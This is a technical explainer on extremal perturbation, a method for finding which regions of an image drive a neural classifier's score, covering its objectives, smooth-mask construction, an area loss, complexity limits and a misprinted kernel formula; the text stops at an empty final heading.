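# Extremal Perturbation with Smooth Masks: Explaining Image and Video Classifiers, and Where the Method Fails

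## The question the method asks of a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "porcupine", "mousetrap" or "tabby cat". The class with the highest number is the prediction. The network computes these numbers using millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why it classified a particular picture as a porcupine. Attribution is the problem of finding which parts of an input are responsible for a model's output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced one approach, extremal perturbation, for still images. It searches for the small part of a picture that keeps the classifier's number for a class high when the rest of the picture is blurred.

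Attribution is only one kind of explanation. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish it from explanations by example, by counterfactual or by rule. They also argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a part of the input to be absent. Extremal perturbation usually represents absence by blurring.

Attributions are useful in practice because accuracy alone can mislead. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could correctly label every polar bear in the test set by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear.

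### Testing importance by changing the picture

One of the earliest attribution methods computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that for a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is always w, so the map doesn't depend on the image being explained. The problem is milder for neural networks because they are nonlinear, but their maps still tend to be diffuse, with strong responses where the image contains nothing obviously relevant.

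The alternative is to edit the picture and run the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph that their classifier labelled "pickup" with probability 0.717. Blurring a box around the truck's back bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted, raised the probability to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen by their own method lowered it to 0.018. Anyone can repeat these edits and check their effect on the classifier, whatever they think of either map.

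A photograph of a porcupine, one of the pictures in the 2019 paper, will serve to fix the terms. Call the photograph x.

The score, Φ(x), is the classifier's output for the class being studied, here "porcupine". It may be the raw value before softmax (the step that converts raw values into probabilities adding up to one) or the probability after it. The mask, m, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged. The perturbation is the change made where the mask is low, usually a blur, though a constant colour or random noise also works. The edited photograph is written m⊗x, and the pixels that the mask keeps form the preserved region.

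There are three things one might want from a mask over the porcupine:

- The preservation objective makes Φ(m⊗x) as large as possible, so that the preserved region is enough for "porcupine" on its own.
- The deletion objective makes Φ((1−m)⊗x) as small as possible. Here the region inside the mask gets the blur, and the rest of the photograph should no longer score as a porcupine.
- The hybrid objective maximises Φ(m⊗x) − Φ((1−m)⊗x), which does both at once.

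In the porcupine photograph, preservation and deletion happen to agree fairly well. Fong and colleagues found that removing a region covering about a fifth of the picture left a score close to that of the fully blurred photograph.

The smallest region sufficient for a prediction can differ from the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal, who proposed the combination behind the hybrid, show a picture of several seals. The smallest region sufficient for a "seal" prediction with over 90% confidence is tiny, covering only part of one face, with whiskers. The smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger, because every other seal is evidence too. A preserved region therefore shows what is sufficient for the prediction, but it is not the complete evidence when a picture contains the same evidence twice.

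A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2 to the power 50,176 possible masks even if each pixel is either kept or blurred, which is far too many to try. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for that copy. The method of Fong and Vedaldi, like its 2019 successor, instead improves a single mask step by step, which requires gradients from the classifier.

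### The 2017 objective

Maximising the score alone would be pointless for preservation, since a mask that keeps the whole picture does well and identifies nothing. Fong and Vedaldi, who called their method meaningful perturbation, therefore charged the mask for its size and for its roughness. In the notation of the 2019 paper, the preservation version looks for

m = argmax ( Φ(m⊗x) − λ‖m‖₁ − βS(m) )

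where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask's values, S(m) measures how abruptly those values change between neighbouring pixels, and λ and β are weights that the user sets. (The 2017 paper writes the two weights as λ₁ and λ₂, and keeps β for an exponent inside the roughness term.)

The researchers usually used the deletion version, run for 300 steps on a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells enlarged to the picture's size. On a photograph of a flute, blurring the masked region lowered the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. In a manual check, blurring a box over the jar lowered the probability from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring one over the spoon lowered it to 0.015. The researchers guessed that the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars, and a look through some of them appeared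 to support this.

### Masks that act as adversarial inputs

The roughness term makes the mask neater and also limits which masks the search can settle on. Without some restriction, the search tends to produce a mask that has nothing to do with the content of the picture.

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, pictures with small, carefully chosen changes that a person would hardly notice but that completely alter the prediction. A mask with a free value at every pixel can make such changes. Blurring or darkening scattered pixels by slightly different amounts draws a fine pattern on the picture, and a search that follows the gradient of the score will find the pattern with the largest effect. The score term does not favour removing the porcupine over drawing a pattern that disrupts the network. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fong (2020)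 describes the extreme case as a mask that in effect draws another object.

In one example from Fong and Vedaldi, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of an espresso cup, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In another, the mask put sharp artefacts in the sky around a maypole and left the pole unchanged, and the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Both masks score very well but are worthless as attributions, because the network would practically never receive such pictures in normal use. Dabkowski and Gal produced the same effect on a picture of a tabby cat with a mask whose changes are almost invisible.

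The maypole run used the paper's default weights on size and roughness, but it faded pixels to a constant colour instead of blurring them, and it lowered the scores of the top five classes together. A roughness penalty therefore does not guarantee a mask free of artifacts. Sharp contrasts are easier to create with constant colours or noise than with blur. Fong and Vedaldi added two more precautions. They used a coarse mask, which cannot hold a fine pattern, and they randomly shifted the mask relative to the picture by a few pixels at each step, so that a pattern that works only in exact alignment is no longer effective.

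The hazard remains with newer networks. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) say that unconstrained optimisation of an input inevitably leaves the domain of natural pictures. Their method optimises masks over text as well as images. It combines the preservation and deletion objectives and encourages each mask value to spread to its neighbours, but it still has adjustable weights on size and smoothness.

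### Three terms without a common unit

Those weights are the second fault of the 2017 objective, and the one Fong and colleagues set out to remove in 2019. They object that the objective's three terms, a class score, a quantity of pixels and a total of differences between neighbours, are "not commensurate". Adding the terms requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others, and no fact about the classifier or the picture determines that.

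The effect of the size penalty depends heavily on its weight. In the deletion version, the penalty applies to the deleted cells, of which there are at most 784. With the default weight of 0.0001, deleting the entire picture adds a penalty of 784 × 0.0001, or about 0.08 on the probability scale. With a weight of 0.001, which Fong and Vedaldi used for their object localisation experiment, the penalty is 0.78. The first penalty is small next to a confident prediction, while the second nearly rules out a large mask. Switching from probabilities to raw scores changes the balance again, since a probability cannot exceed 1, while the raw scores for the porcupine photograph are plotted on an axis that runs to 35.

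The authors had to retune accordingly. In the supplementary materials to the 2017 paper they list separate weights for masks placed at different layers inside a network. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the size weight rises a hundredfold between the first pooling layer and the last, and the roughness weight drops tenfold. In the localisation experiment, which draws a box around the object from the mask, one version of the test gave an error of 46.0% under the default settings and 43.2% under the special ones. (The special settings also targeted five classes instead of one, so the weights cannot take all the credit.)

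Suppose two settings give two masks for the porcupine, one covering the face with a good score and one covering most of the body with a slightly better score. Each mask is optimal for its own objective, and the method does not rank them, so describing either as "the region responsible" requires stating the λ and β used. Comparing masks for two different photographs at the same setting is also unreliable, because a larger mask may mean that the evidence is more spread out, or only that blurring affected the score differently.

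The supplementary materials to the 2019 paper compare the two methods on the first sixty validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The 2017 masks consistently form one connected blob, even when a picture contains several separate objects of the same class. Fong and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness term. Some of the 2017 masks miss the object altogether or have an unnatural speckle. Fong and colleagues attribute this instability "most likely in part" to the trade-off between the size and smoothness terms.

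Taking the first sixty pictures guards against hand-picking, but the two methods ran on different networks. The new method ran on VGG16 and the old one on GoogLeNet, which its settings had been tuned for. Two networks may well rely on different parts of the same photograph, which could explain why some masks land in different places. The change of network is a poor explanation for the single blobs, which appear regardless of how many objects there are.

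### Three measures of an explanation

Researchers compare attribution methods with a few standard measures. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion score and the insertion score, neither of which needs human labels. (The deletion score is a test applied to a finished explanation, and should not be confused with the deletion objective, which produces one.)

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed from the picture in order of claimed importance, most important first. A low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on.

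The insertion score reverses the process by adding pixels to a heavily blurred copy of the input, most important first. The score is again the area under the curve, but here a high area is good.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang et al., 2016) introduces the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of an explanation falls on a labelled object of the right class. The score is the share of attempts that are hits. This measures agreement with human labels, so an accurate explanation of a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them would score poorly.

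The 2017 method was mediocre at the pointing game. Fong and Vedaldi report that it scored 37.5% on about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of crowded everyday scenes, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre and 51.0% for the best method they tried. They had not expected it to do much better, because the smallest deletion that affects the classifier's output may be a part of the object or something beside it. The method also did poorly on very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness.

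### The 2019 method in order

The 2019 method removes both penalties from the trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance and allowing only masks that are smooth by construction. It then has only the score to maximise.

1. Choose the class score to explain and the fraction of the picture, a, that the mask may keep.
2. Set up a coarse mask with fewer cells than the picture has pixels.
3. Expand it into a smooth mask of full size.
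4. Blur the picture wherever the mask is low.
5. Run the classifier on the result and record the score.
6. Adjust the coarse mask to raise the score while holding its area at a.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the allotted number of iterations is up.
8. Do the same for several other values of a.
9. Report the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score, together with that mask.

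## Fixing the area and finding the smallest sufficient region

Written as a formula, the 2019 search at a fixed area a is:

m_a = argmax Φ(m⊗x), over all smooth masks m with ‖m‖₁ = a|Ω|

where |Ω| is the number of pixels. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a = 0.1 leaves room for about 5,018 of them. "Smooth" means that the mask's values change only gradually from one pixel to the next. The formula contains no weights, so for a given picture, classifier and blur the mask depends only on a. If one mask covers the porcupine's face and another covers most of its body, the second simply had a larger area.

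Fixing the area settles which tenth of the picture does most for the score, but not how much of the picture the classifier needs. For that, Fong and colleagues set a lower bound on the score, Φ₀, and call the smallest area that reaches it the optimal area:

a* = min{a : Φ(m_a⊗x) ≥ Φ₀}

The bound can be any fraction τ of the score on the original photograph, Φ₀ = τΦ(x). In the paper's experiments τ is 1, so the preserved region has to score at least as high as the whole photograph. With this bound, the optimal area was 5% for a mousetrap, 20% for a grey whale and 80% for one photograph of a vulture.

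### The sorted area loss

Gradient-based optimisation changes mask values by small amounts, so the values must be free to vary between 0 and 1, and a penalty must push the mask towards the target area. Penalising the difference between the number of values close to 1 and the target number gives no useful gradient, because a count changes in whole steps, and smoothing the count introduces another parameter to tune. Penalising the difference between the sum of the values and a|Ω| does not force the mask to select a region. For a = 0.2, a mask with the value 0.2 at every pixel has exactly the right sum.

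Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target vector, r_a. This vector has (1−a)|Ω| zeros followed by a|Ω| ones, which is what a mask of area a looks like after sorting if every pixel is either fully kept or fully blurred. The area loss is the sum of the squared differences:

R_a(m) = ‖vecsort(m) − r_a‖²

Take a picture of ten pixels with a = 0.2, so that the target has eight zeros and two ones.

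| Sorted value | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The loss is 0.60. More than half of it comes from the pixel at 0.6, which ranks third when the target area allows only two pixels. The uniform mask of 0.2 has the correct sum but a loss of 1.60 (eight differences of 0.2 and two of 0.8, squared and summed). Only a mask with two ones and eight zeros has zero loss, so the same term controls the area and pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1.

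Gradients can pass through sorting because it only rearranges the list. As long as a small change does not alter the order, each sorted value is the value of one particular pixel, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that pixel and 0 with respect to the others. The positions in the sorted list have no derivative, but the loss does not use them. Fong and colleagues use the sort function of the neural network library PyTorch, which sends the gradient for each sorted value back to the pixel that value came from.

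In the example, the pixel at 0.6 has a gradient of 2 × (0.6 − 0) = 1.2, so the loss pushes it down. The pixel at 0.8 has a gradient of 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4, so the loss pushes it up. If the class score term lifts the first pixel above the second, the two swap ranks and targets. The area loss therefore determines how many pixels stay, while the class score influences which ones.

### A weight that hardly matters

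The search then maximises the score minus the weighted area loss:

m_a = argmax ( Φ(m⊗x) − λR_a(m) ), over all smooth masks m

A weight λ appears again, but here it only controls how strictly the search enforces the mask size set by a.

A very large λ acts almost as a hard constraint. Suppose that the scores of any two masks differ by at most B. A mask that meets the target area exactly has no penalty. Another mask can do better only if its gain in score, which is at most B, exceeds its penalty λR_a, so its area loss R_a must be below B/λ. For the porcupine, B is at most about 35, the height of the plotted axis. Fong and colleagues start λ at 300 and double it twice, to 1,200, which limits the area loss to about 0.03. The mask in the ten-pixel example has an area loss of 0.60, far above that limit.

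They compare the penalty to a logarithmic barrier, which optimisation methods use to keep a search inside the permitted set. The comparison is loose because their search starts well outside that set, with a mask that keeps the whole picture, and the penalty pulls the search in.

A smooth mask cannot jump from 1 to 0, so it always has a rim of intermediate values, and the area loss never quite reaches zero. The supplementary materials present this as a benefit, since a shorter rim adds less to the loss and the search therefore favours compact masks. It also means that λ can influence the mask's shape. If λ were very large, small differences in the length of the rim would outweigh the score, and the search would return the most compact shape instead of the most informative one. At the values used, this effect seems mild, because the published masks often split into pieces that cover separate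 objects.

The loss also penalises masks for being too small, and a one-sided version that penalises only excess area appears in later work on video.

### Raw score or probability

The meaning of the threshold Φ₀ = Φ(x) depends on which score Φ is. Fong and colleagues use the pre-softmax score for the class the dataset labels as correct. If the classifier misclassifies the photograph, the mask therefore explains the score of a class the classifier did not choose.

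Suppose there are two classes, and the whole picture gives the target class a raw score of 10 and its rival 0. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.99995 for the target. A candidate region that lowers the target's score to 6 and leaves the rival's at 0 fails the threshold by a wide margin, yet the target's probability is still 0.9975. The optimal area can therefore be much larger than a confident prediction requires.

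The opposite error is worse. Suppose another region gives the target a score of 12 and the rival 13. It passes because 12 is more than 10, but the classifier now predicts the rival, and the target's probability has dropped to 0.27. The threshold applies only to the target's score, so a region that meets it is sufficient for that score. Calling the region sufficient for the prediction also requires checking the predicted class.

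Raw scores do have advantages for the search. The slope of the probability with respect to the target's raw score is p(1−p), which is about 0.00005 when the target scores 10 and the rival scores 0, so a search on the probability would have almost no gradient to follow. The probability can also rise without any new evidence for the target. Scores of 6 and −4 give the same probability as 10 and 0, and a mask could produce those scores by hiding whatever supported the rival.

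Setting τ to 1 also avoids the problem that raw scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but under a 90% threshold, a score of 10 could fall by only 1, while the same score shifted to 110 could fall by 11. To address this in the supplement's bar charts, which show scores as fractions, Fong and colleagues measure from the score of the fully blurred picture.

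Other papers define a sufficient region differently. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) requires a region to keep at least 90% of the original probability when the rest of the picture is blurred or set to zero. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same threshold and also requires that no smaller part of the region reach it. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which compares 15 image classifiers, requires only that the top class stay the same. All of these rules accept the region that scores 6 against 0 and reject the one that scores 12 against 13. They suit a user who cares about the decision, while the raw threshold suits one who wants to locate the evidence for a single class.

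### The claim that no smaller mask would do

Fong and colleagues make the strong claim that every mask with an area smaller than the optimal one scores below Φ₀. If this is true, a reader could learn from a single picture that all smaller masks fall short, without anyone having to test them.

If some smaller mask reached Φ₀, the best mask of that smaller area would reach it too, and a* would have been smaller. This argument assumes that the search covers every area and finds the true best mask at each one. It also holds only among smooth masks, although the paper states the claim for all masks. Without the smoothness constraint, a mask could form adversarial patterns and might well reach Φ₀ with fewer pixels.

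In practice, the method searches by gradient descent, which can stop at a mask that small changes do not improve even though a quite different mask would score higher. It tries only areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, so when it reports 40% it has not tested anything between 20% and 40%, and when it reports 5% it has not tested anything smaller.

If a mask that keeps 20% of the picture reaches the threshold, then 20% is enough, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the masked picture. A failed search at 10% shows only that this search did not find a suitable mask. The reported a* is therefore best read as an upper bound on the smallest sufficient area.

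For simple shapes, brute force can do better. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 3.8 million square patches, few enough to test them all. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) defines a globally minimal patch as one of the smallest size that is still classified correctly. In 3,418 of 5,000 pictures, the largest drop in confidence came just below that size. Other patches of the same size were often recognisable too, so even a true minimum may not be unique.

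Theoretical results suggest that a similar guarantee is unlikely for regions of arbitrary shape. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier with d binary inputs. A set of inputs is δ-relevant if fixing those inputs and randomising the rest leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is hard because there are very many candidate sets, and checking even one requires computing a probability over all the ways of filling in the remaining inputs.

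We can check whether a set is sufficient by random sampling, if we accept a margin of error. With a margin of 0.1, 220 random fillings give the correct answer at least two times in three. But there are still too many candidate sets to check them all. Even with the margin, no polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as d grows) can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Keeping all d inputs already guarantees a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee little improvement over that.

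Extremal perturbation replaces everything outside a candidate region with one fixed blur, so checking the region takes one run of the classifier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) covers this easier case, where a set of inputs is sufficient if keeping it preserves the top class. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of inputs.

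Their proof for the exact problem relies on the difficulty of deciding whether any assignment of ones and zeros makes a logical formula with n variables true, which has no known polynomial-time solution. The proof uses a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all its inputs are 1. The task is to explain the network's output for the all-ones input. Each candidate set keeps some of the ones and replaces the rest with zeros, so every possible assignment corresponds to a set. Unless all ones satisfy the formula, which is easy to check, a sufficient set smaller than the whole input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

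*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the same construction to show that, for neural networks in general, it is NP-hard even to find a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset. Such a set may be much larger than the smallest sufficient set.

These theorems concern the worst case, including networks built to be difficult, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people routinely solve many NP-hard problems. The theorems also concern sets that either include or exclude each input, whereas the masks here are smooth. They are therefore not evidence that the porcupine mask is far from the smallest, but they do rule out any general guarantee that could support the extremality claim.

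### Guarantees that a user can check

A weaker goal than finding the smallest set is to find a 1-minimal set, in which removing any single member changes the predicted class. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) does this with units inside the network instead of pixels. Its search method comes from software debugging, where it isolates the part of an input that makes a program crash. Suppose there are eight units and the prediction needs only units 2 and 4. The procedure discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3, and stops when removing either remaining unit would change the class. The researchers state that the result may not be the smallest set.

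Even if no single member can be removed from a sufficient set, removing two or more together might still leave a sufficient set. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, rules this out by assuming that any set containing a sufficient set is also sufficient. Under this assumption, if removing several members left a sufficient set, removing just one of them would too, and the single-removal test would have detected it.

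Bassan, Huang and Katz use a small example to show that keeping more of the input can make the original output less likely. A function outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and the input to explain is (0, 1). With nothing fixed and both inputs random, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing the first input at its actual value, 0, lowers the probability to 1/2, because that value counts against an output of 1.

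### When a larger region scores lower

The porcupine photograph shows the same effect. Fong and colleagues plot the score of the best mask against its area. The curve rises above the score of the whole photograph at about 15% of the picture, so the classifier gives a higher porcupine score when the other 85% is blurred.

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the quills add 18 to the score, the face adds 9 and the ground around the animal subtracts 7. The whole picture scores 20. The quills alone score 18, but the quills and the face together score 27, because the blur has removed the ground. A much larger mask has to take the ground back, since the area constraint obliges it to fill its quota. At 100% only one mask is left, and it scores exactly Φ(x). (A real network does not add up regions so neatly, and the blurred surroundings may themselves affect the score.)

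The grid also affects the optimal area. A curve that crosses the threshold at 15% gives an optimal area of 20%, because the grid has no point in between.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) singles out explanations that reproduce the original confidence exactly. It uses the term "adjustment" pixels for those, like the pixels of the ground, that belong to neither the sufficient nor the necessary part but bring the confidence to its original value. A region can leave them out and still meet the threshold of Fong and colleagues, which is a score of at least Φ(x).

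Fong and colleagues expected such reversals to be rare. They hypothesized that hiding evidence can only lower a class score, so the best mask of a larger area should score at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one. They tested this for every pair of areas below a*, and it held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They conclude that in most cases the network integrates evidence monotonically. The test excludes areas above a*, where the porcupine's score rises above the original and then has to fall again.

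Another concern is the number of comparisons. The paper gives only one grid for ImageNet pictures, with six areas, and on that grid there is nothing to compare for many pictures. The supplement shows the mask growing up to the optimal area for 44 labelled pictures from the start of the validation set.

| Optimal area | Tested areas below it | Pairs to compare | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0 | 3 |
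| 10% | 5% | 0 | 13 |
| 20% | 5%, 10% | 1 | 22 |
| 40% or more | 5%, 10%, 20% and any others | 3 or more | 6 |

If the test used this grid, 16 of the 44 pictures, or 36%, could not have failed it. A larger, overlapping set in the supplement gives a similar share, 20 of 58. If 36% also holds for the whole validation set, the 1.55% of pictures that failed all come from the 64% that could have failed, and about 97.6% of that group still passed. But for 22 of the 28 pictures that could have failed, passing means only that the best tenth of the picture scored at least as high as the best twentieth.

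## Building a smooth mask and applying the blur

A mask with a fixed area can still be scattered across the image. A mask covering a tenth of the picture could be one patch over the porcupine's face or 5,018 separate pixels, and the sorted area loss is zero for both. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to produce masks, reports that an area loss alone often leaves isolated specks, and adds a roughness penalty to suppress them. Fong and colleagues instead build every mask from overlapping soft discs, so it cannot contain specks and has much less room for adversarial patterns.

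### From a coarse grid to a full-size mask

The search adjusts the parameter mask m̄, a small grid of values between 0 and 1. The researchers released their code in TorchRay, a library of attribution methods. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* spaces the grid's cells 7 pixels apart by default. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 32 by 32, so the search adjusts 1,024 values instead of 50,176.

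Three steps turn the grid into a mask:

1. Place a kernel on every cell. The kernel, k, is a soft disc that equals 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. Multiply each kernel by the value of its cell. A cell at 0.5 gives a disc of half the height, and a cell at 0 gives nothing.
3. At every pixel, take the largest of the resulting values.

As a formula, where u is a pixel and v runs over the positions of the cells:

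m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Fong and colleagues call this max-convolution. Ordinary convolution takes a weighted average in step 3 instead of the maximum. If a flat kernel covers nine cells, one at 1 and eight at 0, the average is 1/9, or about 0.11, while the maximum is 1. Averaging gives a full 1 only where every cell under the kernel is 1, so any region smaller than the kernel comes out grey. The area loss penalises grey values, and a pixel at 0.11 keeps most of its blur, so the classifier would never receive a small feature in focus.

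Adding the kernels without dividing would avoid the grey, and the TorchRay code offers this as an option. But overlapping kernels then add up to more than 1, so the code has to cap the sum at 1. Their slopes also add up, so the edge of a region gets steeper as more kernels overlap there.

### The smoothness lemma

Max-convolution has two useful properties. Suppose that the kernel and the parameter mask both take values between 0 and 1, that k(0) = 1, and that the kernel never changes by more than K per pixel of distance. Then:

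- At the position of every cell, m̄ ≤ m ≤ 1. A cell at 1 therefore gives a mask value of exactly 1.
- For any two pixels u and u′, |m(u) − m(u′)| ≤ K‖u − u′‖. The mask never changes faster than the kernel.

The proof is short, though the version in Fong and colleagues' supplement has a few incorrect symbols. For the first property, the maximum at u includes the cell at u itself, which contributes k(0)·m̄(u) = m̄(u), so the result is at least m̄(u). It cannot exceed 1 because it is a product of two numbers that are each at most 1.

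For the second, let u be the pixel with the larger mask value, and let v* be the cell that supplies the maximum there, so that m(u) = k(u − v*)·m̄(v*). The same cell also competes at u′, so m(u′) ≥ k(u′ − v*)·m̄(v*). Subtracting gives

m(u) − m(u′) ≤ m̄(v*) · (k(u − v*) − k(u′ − v*)) ≤ m̄(v*) · K‖u − u′‖ ≤ K‖u − u′‖

where the last step holds because m̄(v*) is at most 1.

The kernel in the code has a maximum slope of about 0.058 per pixel. By the lemma, a mask needs at least 17 pixels to go from 1 to 0, so it cannot contain single-pixel dots, sharp lines or fine textures.

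### The smooth maximum

Taking the maximum makes a gradient-based search harder, because at each pixel only the cell that supplies the maximum receives any gradient. The search starts with every cell at 1. Around a pixel that coincides with a cell, nine cells are close enough for the kernel to equal 1, so their values tie for the maximum. Only one of them then receives the gradient that indicates whether keeping that pixel helps the score.

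Fong and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which larger values get exponentially more weight:

smax(f) = Σ fᵢ · exp(fᵢ/T) / Σ exp(fᵢ/T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the largest value dominates. For one value of 1 and eight of 0, the formula reduces to exp(1/T) / (exp(1/T) + 8). At T = 1/3, exp(3) is about 20.1, so the result is about 20.1/28.1, or 0.715.

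| Operator | Result for one 1 and eight 0s |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 |
| Smooth maximum, T = 1/20 | 1.000 |
| Smooth maximum, T = 1/3 | 0.715 |
| Smooth maximum, T = 3 | 0.149 |
| Plain average | 0.111 |

The search uses T = 1/20, which keeps the smooth maximum close to the true maximum but still spreads the gradient. In the nine-way tie, each cell gets a gradient of about 0.12. The temperature has to be this low partly because the code takes the smooth maximum over 81 neighbouring cells. With one 1 and eighty 0s, the smooth maximum at T = 1/3 would be only 0.20 instead of 1.

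The lemma covers only the true maximum, and both properties hold only approximately for the smooth version. A lone cell at 0.1 produces a mask value of 0.0085. At the edge of a lone disc, where the kernel has fallen to 0.25, the mask changes about 1.8 times as fast as the kernel. In the middle of a large region with every cell at 1, the mask reaches only about 0.985, because the average includes cells further away whose kernels have started to fall. The gradient is negative for values more than T below the result, so raising such a value slightly lowers the result, because that value then gets more weight in the average. None of this brings the specks back, but someone reproducing the method should not expect the preserved region to have a mask value of exactly 1.

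### A minus sign missing from the kernel

Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper will run into a misprint. Fong and colleagues give the kernel's profile as

k(z) = exp( max{0, z − 1}² / 4 )

and describe it as flat in the centre and then decaying smoothly. As printed it grows with distance, and it exceeds 1, which breaks the assumptions of the lemma. Each active cell would affect distant pixels more than near ones, and after clipping to 1 the mask would keep nearly everything within the kernel's reach. The exponent needs a minus sign.

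The code has the minus sign, but its constants are different too:

k(z) = exp( −2 · max{0, z − 0.5}² )

where z is the distance divided by 21 pixels, or three cells. With the distance d measured in cells instead, this becomes exp(−max{0, d − 1.5}²/4.5). That is close to the printed formula with its sign corrected, which suggests that the paper also measures distance in cells.

| Distance in cells | As printed | Printed, with minus sign | TorchRay code |
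|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 9.49 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The code's kernel is the wider of the two usable ones, so correcting the sign alone will not reproduce TorchRay's masks exactly. The code also cuts the kernel off by using only a nine-by-nine block of cells for each pixel, so a cell's influence ends 28 pixels away on one side and 34 on the other. The kernel is still at 0.25 at 28 pixels, which leaves a small step at the edge of an isolated disc.

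### Kernel width against area

With these defaults, a single cell set to 1 makes a disc in the mask whose value falls to half its peak about 23 pixels from the centre. The disc is about 46 pixels across, a fifth of the picture's width, and has about 1,640 pixels with values above one half. No fully sharp region can be much smaller than this disc.

The number of discs that fit into a given area depends on how the code measures area. The code extends the mask into a margin around the picture and computes the area loss over the whole frame of 260 by 260 pixels. The margin is presumably there because a region touching the picture's border would otherwise have no rim on that side, and so would use less area than the same region in the middle. With the margin included, a = 0.1 allows 6,760 pixels, which is 13.5% of the picture rather than 10% if the region lies well inside it. A user can find the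 true share by averaging the mask over the picture alone.

A target of 10% therefore has room for about four separate discs, and 5% for two. For a benchmark with small objects, Fong and colleagues went down to 1.8%, which is about 903 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture and less than a single disc. The search must then either exceed the target or lower the cell's value, which leaves nothing fully in focus.

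The area loss penalizes the mask's soft rim, and larger regions incur a larger penalty because their boundaries are longer. Suppose the mask falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over w pixels. The area loss compares the inner half of this rim with 1 and the outer half with 0. Along a line that crosses the rim, the squared differences add up to w/12. A rim 20 pixels wide, roughly what the code's kernel produces, therefore adds about 1.67 to the total squared difference for each pixel of the region's boundary.

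A square region of 71 by 71 pixels has nearly the same area as two squares of 50 by 50 pixels combined. The single square has a boundary of 284 pixels and a loss of about 473, while the two smaller squares together have a boundary of 400 pixels and a loss of about 667.

Whether that difference matters depends on a detail of the loss. Fong and colleagues print it as a sum over pixels, but the code takes the average. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, also write it as an average. With a sum and the paper's final weight of 1,200, the rim of the single square would cost over half a million points, against raw scores of around 35, and the search would ignore the classifier altogether. With the average over 67,600 pixels, the costs are 8.4 points for one square and 11.8 for two. Splitting the region in two then pays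 off if it raises the raw score by more than 3.4 points. (The limit of 0.03 on the area loss, derived above for the same weight, likewise makes sense only for the average. The ten-pixel mask from that example then has a loss of 0.06 instead of 0.60, still over the limit.)

A kernel half as wide would halve the area the rim takes up and let the mask follow finer outlines, but it would also make it easier for the search to produce adversarial patterns. The method removes the weights in the 2017 objective, but the kernel's width is still a choice that affects the mask's shape.

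### What smooth masks can and cannot show

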